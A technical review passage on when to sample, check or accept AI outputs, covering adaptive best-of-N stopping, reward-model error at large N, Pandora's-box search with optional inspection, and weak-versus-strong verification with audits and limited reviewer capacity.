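After each output, BEACON computes how far the best score so far is above the estimated mean, in units of the estimated spread σ. It then uses a precomputed table to find the highest cost, in the same units, at which generating another output would still be worthwhile. If this figure is above c/σ, where c is the actual cost of another output, BEACON continues. It is more likely to stop when the best score is high. It is also more likely to stop when the spread is small, because further outputs would probably resemble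 those it already has.

BEACON can therefore stop early when all the outputs are equally poor, so an early stop is no evidence that the output is right. Equal quality across outputs would be a good reason to stop if the aim were to measure a model's average performance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a similar rule for evaluations, under which testing stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The rule removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials across nine validation settings without changing the overall conclusions.

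Wan and colleagues tested BEACON on 120 competition-style mathematics problems. The table gives the results with the larger of their two reward models.

| Model | Accuracy, one output | Accuracy, best of 32 | Accuracy, BEACON | Outputs per problem, BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

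BEACON generated 51% to 84% fewer outputs than best-of-32, but its accuracy was slightly lower in every comparison, where a difference of one percentage point is only about one problem. These figures are therefore not comparable with the 15% to 35% reductions reported by Kalayci and colleagues, who held quality equal. The baseline also generated 32 outputs for every problem, and a smaller fixed N might have done nearly as well for the stronger models. However, Wan and colleagues report that BEACON was more accurate than best-of-N when both generated the same average number of outputs.

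Lowering the cost setting, c, brings quickly diminishing returns. In a calibration test, the system generated 4.1 outputs on average at c = 0.50 and reached 47.8% accuracy. At c = 0.10, it generated 12.8 outputs and reached 52.9%, and at c = 0.01, it generated 28.4 and reached 54.2%. The first 8.7 additional outputs thus raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while the next 15.6 raised it by only 1.3.

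Setting c also puts a price on each point of score. Wan and colleagues suggest a default of 0.1, so in their example, where an output costs $0.01, one point is worth $0.10. At that price per point, c would exceed 10 if a person had to read each output at a cost of $1. Scores in their example only range from about −3 to 3, so sampling would not be worthwhile. A team that pays people to read every output must value quality far more than this default implies.

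Both methods start afresh with each prompt. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2026 method, LAND, that uses earlier prompts by fitting a mixture of reward distributions to them. It sets the cost so that the average number of outputs meets a target.

### Sampling in batches

Generating one output at a time is slow. With enough hardware, a system can generate 40 outputs in parallel in little more time than it takes to generate one, whereas the stopping rule would generate about 20 one after another. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two batches. Their system generates a first batch, then decides whether to generate a second, and how large to make it, based on the first batch's best score and how long that batch took.

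The simulations covered 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt dataset. Ignoring delay, the two-batch rule generated 10.1% fewer outputs than best-of-40 at equal quality. If the distribution had been known, the reduction would have been 25.0% with two batches and 48.75% with outputs sampled one at a time. Limiting generation to two batches so that the system can answer quickly therefore loses about 24 percentage points of the possible reduction, and having to estimate the distribution loses another 15.

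*Batched Pandora's Box* considers searches in which each batch has a setup cost. In this setting, a searcher who can sample repeatedly from the same sources should find the batch with the highest reservation value and repeat it until the best result in a batch reaches that value. In the uniform example, suppose each batch costs 0.05 plus 0.005 per output. The best batch then has ten or eleven outputs and a threshold of about 0.82, compared with 0.67 for single outputs. A reviewer who has to read up on a task again before checking anything also incurs a fixed cost of this kind.

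### When the score differs from the true worth

The theory defines v as what an output is worth to the person who acts on it, but nearly all of these experiments use a reward model's score, or a quantity derived from one, as v. Checking an output this way takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the output is right. The guarantees concern score minus sampling cost, so they would hold even if the reward model gave wrong answers higher scores than right ones. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of optimality assumes accurate scores and independent samples.

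A stopping threshold makes the accuracy of the highest scores especially important. When the score distribution is known, the output that ends the search is a random draw from all outputs that score above the threshold, so its expected true worth is the average true worth of those outputs. In the uniform example, they are the top 42% at c = 0.09, the top 10% at c = 0.005 and the top 2% at c = 0.0002. As the cost per sample falls, the result depends on a smaller group of outputs, and a reward model that is accurate on most comparisons can still be wrong about that group.

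In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse the same problem for a fixed N. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, and at N = 64 about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% by score. They propose measuring the average true value of the top-scoring outputs minus the average for all outputs. A stopping rule with the same cutoff gains exactly this difference, before sampling costs, over taking the first output. A team can estimate it by paying for reliable checks on some of the highest-scoring outputs from past tasks.

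The harm from a large N depends on the scorer's errors. Gui and colleagues show that when a score equals true value plus an independent error, quality keeps rising with N if the errors are normally distributed. It levels off if they follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common. With still heavier tails, extreme scores contain almost no information about true value as N grows, and the selected output is no better on average than a random one. If errors are largest for poor outputs, the selected output can be worse than a random one, even if the errors are normal.

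In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada give a formula for roughly when this becomes a problem. They assume that right and wrong outputs each have normally distributed scores. If right outputs score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong score catches up with the best right score at about

N = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)),

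where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of right outputs, and μ₂ and σ₂ those of wrong ones. Suppose the means are 1 and 0. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the wrong outputs catch up at about 7 samples. With 1 and 1.25, they catch up only at about 3,000. A small difference in how widely wrong answers' scores vary can therefore decide whether more sampling is safe.

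On real data, such failures seem uncommon at moderate N. Gui and colleagues examined public sets of 32 answers per prompt from four language models on five kinds of task and found few failures, all in code generation. In a separate test with up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, no reward model given both question and answer produced a clear decline. But when one reward model was given only the answers, the best N fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy at N = 256 was 6 percentage points below its peak. Results with 32 answers do not rule out a decline at several hundred, because selection at larger N depends on higher scores than the smaller sets can contain.

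A more informative score makes even a simple threshold useful. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) returns the first answer that scores above a threshold, which the experimenters varied rather than derived from costs. On Countdown, where the task is to build a target number from given ones, about two outputs per prompt beat majority voting at any budget. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method clearly beat majority voting only at small budgets. In *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), raw scores clustered so closely that they did not help decide how many samples each question needed. Calibration brought the predicted chances of success closer to the observed frequencies, and the scores then allowed a gradual trade-off between accuracy and computation.

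Yano and colleagues also suggest stopping before additional samples make the selected output worse, even if those samples are free. Their method fits two normal distributions to the scores without knowing which outputs are right, then estimates the N at which the best score among the wrong outputs matches the best score among the right ones. It assumes the group with the higher average score is the right one, so it fails if wrong outputs score higher on average.

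## Accepting an output unchecked: search with optional inspection, and tests on AI agents

In Weitzman's search problem, the searcher has to open a box before taking it. A team that merges a patch nobody has read is taking a closed box. Search theorists call problems that allow this optional (or nonobligatory) inspection. Being able to skip inspection can be worth a lot, but it makes the best plan much harder to find.

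### The two approaches again

As before, the steady result is worth 100 or 55 (77.5 on average) and costs 15 to check. The bold one is worth 240 one time in five and nothing otherwise, and costs 20 to check. If a result must be checked before it is used, the best plan is worth 78 on average.

If the team may skip checks, it should still check the bold result first and use it if it is worth 240. Otherwise, it should take the steady result unchecked. This plan is worth −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 77.5 = 90. This is 12 more than if the team had to check a result before using it, because it avoids the steady check, which costs 15, with probability 0.8. Skipping that check loses nothing, since the team would have taken the steady result whatever the check showed.

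Suppose the steady result also has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would cost the team 400. Accepting it unchecked is then worth 0.95 × 77.5 − 0.05 × 400 = 53.6. Checking first is worth 0.95 × 77.5 − 15 = 58.6, if the check reveals the fault in time to discard the result. The team should therefore check the steady result after all, which raises the value of the whole plan from 70.9 to 74.9. Checking and not checking are worth the same when the possible loss is 300, because 5% of 300 is 15, the cost of the check.

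For a single output and a fallback of known worth, Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, works out the best choice using two numbers. One is the reservation value z. The other is a backup value b, which solves

E[max(b − v, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average amount by which the output falls short of b. A person whose fallback is worth exactly b gains nothing by checking the output instead of taking it unchecked. If b is below z, she should take the output unchecked when her fallback is worth less than b, check the output when her fallback is worth between b and z, and keep the fallback when it is worth more than z. If b is above z, checking is never worthwhile, and she should compare the output's average worth with her fallback's.

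| | Steady | Steady, with a 5% risk of losing 400 | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup value b | 85 | −100 | 25 |
| Reservation value z | 70 | 68 | 140 |
| Fallbacks at which to check | none | −100 to 68 | 25 to 140 |

The rare fault hardly changes z, which depends on how good the output might be, but it lowers b by 185. Anyone who wants to skip a check therefore needs to know about rare losses, and a short record of past outputs gives little information about them. If 5% of outputs have the fault, a team that has used 20 outputs has a 36% chance of never having seen it.

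### Why the simple rule breaks down

With several outputs, whether to check one of them can depend on what the others turn out to be worth. Here is an example from Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, restated with AI outputs instead of boxes. A team wants to speed up a program and will use either a small patch or a complete rewrite. Each may fail to save any time, but neither can do harm. The patch has a 50% chance of working, is worth 100 if it does, and is free to check. The rewrite has a 10% chance of working, is worth 1,000 if it does, and costs 45 to check.

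The team should test the patch first, since that is free. If the patch fails, the team gives up nothing by taking the rewrite unchecked, which is worth 100 on average. If the patch works, taking the rewrite unchecked would mean giving up a guaranteed 100 for a gamble with the same average. Checking the rewrite first lets the team keep the patch if the rewrite fails, which is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 − 45 = 145. This plan is worth 122.5 on average, while a team that decides whether to check the rewrite before testing the patch can get only 100.

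The order of checking can change too. Suppose the AI system has also written a refactoring, a reorganisation of the existing code.

| | Patch | Refactoring | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth if it works | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance that it works | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average worth | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Cost of the check | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Reservation value | 100 | 150 | 550 |

The best order for checking the refactoring and the rewrite depends on whether the patch works. If the patch fails, the team should check the refactoring next. If the refactoring works, the team should then check the rewrite, and if not, it should take the rewrite unchecked. From that point, this plan is worth 134, compared with 127 for checking the rewrite first. If the patch works, the team should check the rewrite first, which is worth 163, compared with 161 for checking the refactoring first.

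Beyhaghi and Kleinberg describe a three-box problem of Doval's with the same feature, where the contents of the first box determine which box to open next. Chawla, Christou and colleagues (2026) note in *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* that this can happen even when every box has only two possible values, as it does here.

Weitzman could summarise a closed box in one number because the only thing the searcher could do with it was open it. With optional inspection, she can also take it unopened, and which is better depends on the other boxes. Scully and Doval (2024), in *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, give this as the reason Gittins-type index rules generally stop being optimal.

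Beyhaghi and Cai report that, under the best plan, at most one particular output is ever taken unchecked, whatever the checks of the others reveal. In the example, that output is the rewrite. They also report that the order of checking needs to change at most once during the search, so an initial order and one threshold per output are enough to describe the whole plan.

### Plans that a team can compute

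Beyhaghi and Kleinberg study simpler plans called committing policies. Before opening anything, the searcher decides which boxes she will never open and which she will never take unopened, and fixes the order for opening the second group. After that, she can only decide when to stop. She needs to reserve at most one box to take unopened, because she would always prefer the one with the highest average. If the boxes are n AI outputs, she therefore has n + 1 plans to compare, one that never accepts an output unchecked and one for each output she could reserve. To value a plan, she treats the reserved output as a known reward equal to its average and applies Weitzman's rule to the rest.

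In the steady and bold example, requiring every check is worth 78, reserving the steady result is worth 90, and reserving the bold result is worth 62.5. Reserving the steady result is also the best plan overall, not just the best of these three.

The better of two crude plans guarantees at least half the best achievable value. One is to follow Weitzman's rule and always check an output before taking it. The other is to take the output with the highest average value without checking anything. The best plan's value comes partly from outputs it checks and partly from outputs it takes unchecked. The first crude plan is worth at least as much as the checked part and the second at least as much as the unchecked part, so the better of the two is worth at least half the total.

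Beyhaghi and Kleinberg prove that the best committing policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best plan's value for any number of boxes, and at least 80% for two. The two-box guarantee cannot be higher, as the example of the patch and the rewrite shows. As the rewrite becomes less likely to work but proportionally more valuable, the best plan's value approaches 125, while the value of every committing policy stays at 100. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg thought the 80% guarantee might hold for any number of boxes. Beyhaghi and Cai report that Guha and colleagues had already proved this in 2008, in work on wireless networks that few others in the field knew about until recently.

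Committing policies are probably the most useful of these results for someone overseeing AI outputs, because the overseer only has to choose one backup and order the other outputs. The overseer can also do better than the guarantee by recomputing the plans after each result. With the patch, the refactoring and the rewrite, the best committing policy is worth 136. Testing the patch first and then choosing the best committing policy for the other two is worth 145, and the best possible plan is worth 148.5.

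Doval identifies cases in which committing in advance loses nothing. In one of them, as Beyhaghi and Kleinberg explain, all checks cost the same and the outputs have the same average value but can be ranked by how widely their values are spread. Independent samples from one model fit this description because their distributions are identical. Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.30 and worth 100 if right, a check costs 20, and a wrong answer does no harm. With two samples, the best plan is to check one and, if it is wrong, take the other unchecked. This plan is worth 31, compared with 17 when every check is required. With ten samples, the option to take the last one unchecked raises the value only from 32 to 33, because one of the first nine is usually right. If acting on a wrong answer loses 400, the option is worth nothing, because taking a sample unchecked loses 250 on average.

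Doval also solves the case where every check costs the same and each output has two possible values, with the lower value the same for all outputs. This covers many right-or-wrong tasks, as long as every output takes about the same time to review and every mistake does about the same harm.

Fu, Li and Liu (2022) prove in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that no efficient method finds the best plan in every case unless P = NP. They also give an approximation scheme, a family of methods that come as close to the best value as the user chooses. For any fixed margin, such as 1%, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though it may grow steeply as the margin shrinks. Beyhaghi and Cai also found such a scheme. Neither the hardness result nor the schemes matter much to a team with three or four candidates, which can work backwards through every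 possible sequence of results, as in the example above. The hardness result applies to long lists of outputs that differ from one another, and for those a committing policy is much easier to explain and apply than an approximation scheme.

Local hedging, the method of Scully and Doval, decides separately for each output whether to commit to checking it. It suits problems in which every candidate would eventually work but needs an unknown amount of repair, and the team wants the lowest total cost of checking and repair. Let μ be the average repair cost, c the cost of a check, and u the reservation price, which is the known repair cost at which checking this output instead would just break even. When u is below μ, the team commits to checking the output with probability

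(μ − u) / (μ − u + cu/μ)

and otherwise commits to never checking it. It then applies Weitzman's rule, treating each output it will not check as one with a known repair cost of μ. Suppose an output needs repairs costing 0 or 80 with equal probability, and a check costs 10. Then μ is 40, u is 20, and the team should commit to checking with probability 0.8. If all the outputs are like this, the average total cost is at most 20% above the lowest possible. For any set of outputs, the excess is at most a third.

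When the aim is to gain rewards, which is closer to most of the cases considered here, local hedging guarantees only half the best value. Scully and Doval point out that a single coin toss between the two crude plans gives the same guarantee. Local hedging is mainly useful for choosing several outputs that have to fit together, because the number of committing policies then grows quickly, while local hedging still needs only two numbers for each output.

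### Agents that verify or commit

AI agents face the same choice when they can either test an assumption or act on it. *Calibrate-Then-Act*, by Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, uses three tasks to examine how well agents choose when each check multiplies the final reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. Before discounting, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 0.55, one check reduces the reward for a correct answer by 45%, and two checks reduce it by 70%.

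- The box task is the one mentioned earlier, here with three boxes and a single prize. The agent can verify a box or commit to one and end the game.
- In the question task, the agent answers questions about little-known facts, either immediately or after retrieving a document.
- In the file task, the agent answers a question about a data file whose formatting it does not know. It can pay for tests that each reveal one formatting property, or run code based on its best guess. The name of the file gives clues to the format.

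The researchers put explicit probabilities into the agent's prompt. For the box task, they supplied the true probabilities. For the question task, they asked the model how confident it was that it could answer without a document, then used past questions to convert its stated confidence into an estimated chance of being right. This conversion reduced the expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. The error is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, measured across groups of answers with similar confidence. The original confidence was off by about 62 percentage points on average, which makes it useless as p in any of the rules above. But a low error does not show that the new estimates are higher for easy questions than for hard ones. The model answered 22.6% of the questions correctly without a document, so an estimate of 22.6% for every question would also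 have had an error near zero.

For the file task, the researchers trained a small predictor to infer a file's format from its name. It was right about 67% of the time, which was roughly the best possible because they had chosen the formats at random.

The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Rewards in the table are after discounting.

| Task | Reward without supplied probabilities | Reward with them |
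|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Questions | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Files, without further training | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Files, after training on the task | 0.259 | 0.268 |

In the box task, the agent followed the best plan 94% of the time when it had the probabilities and 23% of the time when it didn't. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because an agent can't work out the best plan without the probabilities. A more telling comparison is with the agent that had the probabilities but whose step-by-step reasoning the researchers had switched off. It followed the best plan only 20% of the time and tended to verify box after box whatever the cost.

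The gain in the question task is small enough that it could be due to chance. In the file task, the trained agent without probabilities always ran at least one test before running any code, even when running code cost little. The trained agent with probabilities adjusted its choice to the costs. Its advantage over the agent without them was statistically significant when running code cost no more than a test, but not when it cost two or four times as much.

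Giving an agent inaccurate probabilities can be worse than giving it none. With confidently wrong estimates, the agent earned a reward of 0.203, compared with 0.259 for the trained agent without probabilities. With estimates that treated every format as equally likely, it earned 0.251.

### A short rule that verifies too often

*Calibrate-Then-Act* also gives a rule for the box task: commit to the most probable box if its probability exceeds γ, and otherwise verify it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 0.55. Under this rule, the agent should verify, since 0.5 is below 0.55. Committing at once earns 0.50 on average. If the agent verifies first, it finds the prize half the time. Otherwise, the remaining boxes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent does best to commit to the likelier one. Verifying is therefore worth 0.55 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.44, which is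 less than the 0.50 from committing at once, so the rule is wrong.

The correct comparison takes account of what the agent can still earn if the box turns out to be empty. Let q be the probability of the most probable box and V the value of continuing with the remaining boxes after finding it empty. The value of the current position is then the larger of

q and γ(q + (1 − q)V).

One finds V by applying the same formula to the remaining boxes, and V is 1 when only one box is left, because it must hold the prize. It follows that the agent should commit when

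q ≥ γV / (1 − γ + γV).

In the example, V is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.42. The threshold equals γ only when V is 1, as it is when two boxes remain. With more boxes, a failed check can leave the agent unsure, so checking is worth less than the short rule implies. An agent following the short rule never commits when verifying would be better, because verifying can never earn more than γ, but it sometimes verifies when committing would be better. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rule is wrong for every γ between 0.50 and about 0.62.

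*Calibrate-Then-Act* gives the full recursion in Appendix H and judges the agents against it, so the error in the short rule doesn't affect the reported results. However, an agent that used the short rule would run too many checks.

### Models that buy unnecessary tests

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested how seven models rely on partners who make mistakes. The simulated tasks state every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the expected cost of each choice exactly. In 74 of the scenarios, a model works with two partners and can pay to test one of them before the work begins. One of the partners may later be replaced. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of these scenarios and not in the other 32.

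| Model | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Of these, tests with no benefit at all | Worthwhile tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 18 | 2 |

In total, the models bought an unnecessary test in 108 of 224 opportunities and skipped a worthwhile one in only 21 of 294. GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes in the 74 scenarios, so at least one language model can reliably calculate whether a test is worth buying when it has all the numbers.

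Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 could not reduce the expected cost of later decisions. The other 47 could, but by less than the tests cost. In one scenario, a team assembling evidence from several sources could pay 0.30 to test one of them, which reduced its expected later costs by only 0.046. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought the test. This raised the expected total cost from 10.01 to 10.26, or about 2.5%, so a high rate of unnecessary tests does not necessarily mean large losses.

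All but one of the 108 tests were of the partner who was certain to stay. The models may have reasoned, correctly, that information about this partner would remain useful for longer, but they did not compare the value of that information with the fee.

Claude Sonnet 5 was much less willing to pay for information when the option that provided it was not presented as a test. Chu and Huang compared seven pairs of scenarios with the same payoffs and initial probabilities. In one scenario of each pair, the model could buy an explicit audit of a partner's work. In the other, it could learn about the partner by choosing a slightly more expensive way to divide the work. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven cases where that was best, but never chose the informative division of work. So how often a model pays for checks is a poor measure of how well it judges the value of information.

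In a separate set of 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models exact probabilities. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but got five newly wrong. The gain was much larger in the box task of *Calibrate-Then-Act*, probably because the agent there had no other way to know the probabilities, whereas Chu and Huang's models could already derive them from the stated rules and the results so far. Those models often failed to take the next step of working out whether any possible test result would change what they did.

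## A cheap check before an expensive one: weak and strong verification

A team with a thousand AI outputs on different tasks rarely knows the exact probability that each is right. It usually has a rougher signal, such as a score from a second model, the agreement among repeated answers, or a quick automatic test. These weak checks cost almost nothing but are often wrong. A strong check, such as a careful reading by an expert, is expensive, and its result is treated as final. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani and colleagues work out how to use a weak check to decide which outputs get a strong one.

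### Two thresholds

The weak check gives each output a score w between 0 and 1. The system accepts the output, rejects it, or runs a strong check and follows the result. Suppose for now that the score is calibrated, meaning that a fraction w of outputs with score w are right. Let a be the loss from accepting a wrong output and b the loss from rejecting a right one, both measured in units of the cost of one strong check. Without a strong check, the expected loss is a(1 − w) for accepting the output and bw for rejecting it.

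Checking is better than rejecting when w is above 1/b, and better than accepting when w is below 1 − 1/a. The system should therefore reject below 1/b, accept above 1 − 1/a, and run a strong check in between. With a = L/c and b = B/c, these thresholds are c/B and 1 − c/L, the same limits the opening section gave for a single output, but applied to the score w instead of p. For B = 100, L = 400 and c = 20, they are again 0.20 and 0.95.

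The cost b depends on what happens after a rejection. If the system generates another output for the same task, rejecting a correct one may add little more than an extra attempt. The lower threshold then rises, and the system can reject more outputs without a strong check.

### Why the score must be calibrated and decisive

Comparing a score with these thresholds makes sense only if the score is calibrated. Suppose outputs with a score of 0.97 are right only 90% of the time. The system accepts them unchecked, for an average value of 50, although a strong check would have raised the average to 70.

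A calibrated score can still be useless, for example if every output gets the same score. The table compares four calibrated scorers when half of all outputs are right. Each scorer gives its lower score to half the outputs and its higher score to the other half. The cost includes strong checks and the average cost of mistakes.

| Scores | Best action | Average cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for all | Check all | 20 |
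| 0.30 or 0.70 | Check all | 20 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | Reject the low half, check the high half | 15 |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | Reject the low half, accept the high half | 5 |

The scorer in the second row is more informative than the one in the first, but it saves nothing because its scores never cross a threshold. Kiyani and colleagues use "sharpness" to mean how often scores are close to 0 or 1. How close they need to be depends on the stakes. With L = 400, a score of 0.90 is too low to accept an output, while 0.10 is low enough to reject one.

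### Learning the thresholds, with random audits

A new scorer is rarely calibrated, and the mix of tasks can change. Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose Selective Strong Verification, an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as outputs arrive. The user chooses two error targets instead of B and L. α limits the share of wrong outputs that the system accepts unchecked, and β limits the share of right outputs that it rejects unchecked. For each output, the algorithm does the following:

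1. If the score is between the two thresholds, it always runs a strong check.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, it accepts or rejects the output accordingly. With a small probability q, however, it runs a strong check first and follows the result.
3. If a strong check shows that the output is wrong, it moves the upper threshold. It raises the threshold by η(1 − α)/q if the output scored above it, and lowers it by ηα/q otherwise. Here η is a step size, and q is 1 for outputs between the thresholds.
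4. If a strong check shows that the output is right, it moves the lower threshold in the same way, lowering it by η(1 − β)/q if the output scored below it and raising it by ηβ/q otherwise.

Dividing by q makes up for the wrong outputs that nobody checked. Suppose α = 0.05, η = 0.01 and q = 0.1, and 5 of every 100 wrong outputs score above the upper threshold. The system audits an average of 0.5 of those five, and each audit raises the threshold by 0.095. The other 95 wrong outputs lower it by an average of 0.0005 each. The total rise and the total fall both average 0.0475, so the threshold stays, on average, where 5% of wrong outputs score above it.

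Without the random audits, the system would get no feedback on the outputs it accepts. Suppose the company updates the scoring model, and the new version gives nearly every output 0.99. The system then accepts almost everything, no strong check catches its mistakes, and the threshold never moves. Audits can reveal this problem, but they require running strong checks on some outputs that look fine, which a reviewer may find hard to justify on any particular day.

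The algorithm guarantees that the share of wrong outputs accepted unchecked stays below α plus a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, with no assumptions about the tasks, the model or the scorer. With η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs and 3 points after 100,000. Error rates in the experiments were much closer to their targets than this worst case. With both targets at 5%, the final error rates on mathematics problems were between 4.3% and 5.3%.

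The guarantee holds only on average over all outputs. With a 10% target, the system can accept 5% of 900 wrong answers on easy topics and 55% of 100 wrong answers on a hard one. Someone who only asks about the hard topic gets little protection. Kiyani and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm using only the score, not the prompt or the answer, and they leave context-dependent thresholds to future work.

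The target α also limits the false-accept rate but not the precision. If 80 of every 100 outputs are wrong, a 5% target can still let through 4 wrong outputs along with the 20 correct ones, so a sixth of the accepted outputs would be wrong.

### What the strong checks added

One experiment used four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat estimated the probability that the digit was correct, and a program served as the strong check by comparing the digit with the puzzle's unique solution.

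| Error targets (α = β) | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scores only | 33.6% | 0 |
| 0.30 | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 0.05 | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 0.01 | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check on every proposal | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With targets of 0.01, the system needed 46% fewer strong checks than if it had checked every proposal, and its solve rate was only 1.1 percentage points lower. Going from 1.24 to 2.06 strong checks per puzzle takes about 26 extra checks for each additional puzzle solved, while going from 2.87 to 5.32 takes about 220. That last increase is therefore worthwhile only if solving another puzzle is worth more than about 220 checks.

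The savings were smaller on hard mathematics problems. On level 5 of MATH, the hardest level of a standard set of competition problems, the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem. When it checked every solution, it used 2.8 strong checks per problem and reached 63.5%. The extra checks were still useful, because the system solved about one more problem for every 23 of them.

The difference comes from the weak scores. On level 2, right solutions had an average score of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.33. On level 5, the averages were 0.64 and 0.26, and the two groups overlapped much more. The average distance of a score from 0.5 (the maximum possible is 0.5) fell from 0.467 on level 2 to 0.448 on level 3 and 0.358 on level 5. There were also more errors to catch on level 5, where the model got only 48% of solutions right, compared with 92% on level 2. A weak check is therefore least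 able to replace a strong one on problems the model most often gets wrong.

In the mathematics experiment, GPT-4o did the strong check by comparing each solution with a known answer. Nobody has a known answer to a problem they need solved, and having an expert read the solution would cost far more. The experiment therefore shows how many strong checks a system can avoid, but not how much money that would save.

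### Dividing a fixed number of checks

So far, the system could run a strong check whenever one was worthwhile. But a team of reviewers has a fixed number of hours, and if there are too many outputs, some that should be checked won't be.

If each output belongs to a separate task and the strong check is perfect, a check adds the smaller of (1−p)L and pB, minus its cost c, as in the opening section. Because the tasks are separate, these amounts add up, so the team should rank the outputs by this amount and work down the list until it runs out of checks or the amount reaches zero.

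Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, B = L = 100, c = 5 and capacity for 200 checks. A check is worth most at p = 0.50, where it adds 45. With unlimited capacity, the team would check the 900 outputs with p between 0.05 and 0.95. With 200 checks, it covers only those with p between 0.40 and 0.60. The table shows what happens when the number of outputs doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same.

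| | 1,000 outputs | 2,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Range of p that the team checks | 0.40–0.60 | 0.45–0.55 |
| Outputs accepted unchecked | 400 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs among them | about 80 | about 203 |
| Right outputs discarded unchecked | about 80 | about 203 |
| Net value of the last check | 35 | 40 |
| Total net value | 33,000 | 58,500 |

Twice as many outputs lead to two and a half times as many accepted errors, although neither the model nor the reviewers have become worse. The total net value still rises because most of the additional outputs the team accepts are right. It would have doubled to 66,000 if the checks had doubled too.

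Economists call the net value of the last check the shadow price of capacity. For a team with 200 checks for 1,000 outputs, it is 35, so the team should act as if each check cost 40, the actual cost of 5 plus the shadow price. The two thresholds are then 40/100 and 1 − 40/100, as in the table. The team can also use the shadow price to work out how much to pay for one more hour of reviewing.

The order in which the team checks outputs matters as much as how many it can check. Without any checks, the 1,000 outputs are worth 25,000. The best ranking adds 8,000. Checking 200 outputs at random adds 4,000, and checking the 200 least likely to be right adds only 1,000, since the team would have discarded those anyway. At the opening section's stakes, the best outputs to check are those with p near 0.80, rather than 0.50. If some checks take longer than others, the team should rank outputs by net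 value per hour.

Random audits have to use the same capacity. If the team reserves 20 of its 200 checks for outputs it would otherwise accept, the total falls by about 400, or 1.2%. That loss seems reasonable, because the ranking depends on p being roughly right.

### Tests of the ranking

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested several ways to rank chest X-rays for review when a radiologist can review only a fixed share of them. They used 500 X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions, and an AI classifier estimated the probability of each condition. The proposed ranking is based on predictions of what the radiologist would conclude and how much that would improve the decision. A simpler ranking uses only the distance between the AI's probability and the threshold at which the decision changes.

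When both kinds of error counted equally and the radiologist could review 10% of the images, the proposed ranking gained 0.088 per image out of a possible 0.100, with a correct decision worth 1. The simpler ranking gained 0.074 and random selection 0.039. When a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, the proposed ranking gained 0.100 and the simpler one 0.097, while choosing the images about which the AI was most uncertain gained 0.077. A team with no model of its reviewers can therefore do well if it knows how much each kind of error matters.

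The third set of stakes, in which a false alarm counted five times as much, left almost nothing to gain. No ranking gained more than about 0.003, and a review had no estimated value for 18 of the 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. The radiologists still knew things that the classifier did not, but their opinions almost never changed the best decision. Shah and colleagues took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, which weakens the test because a radiologist who was right against the majority counted as wrong.

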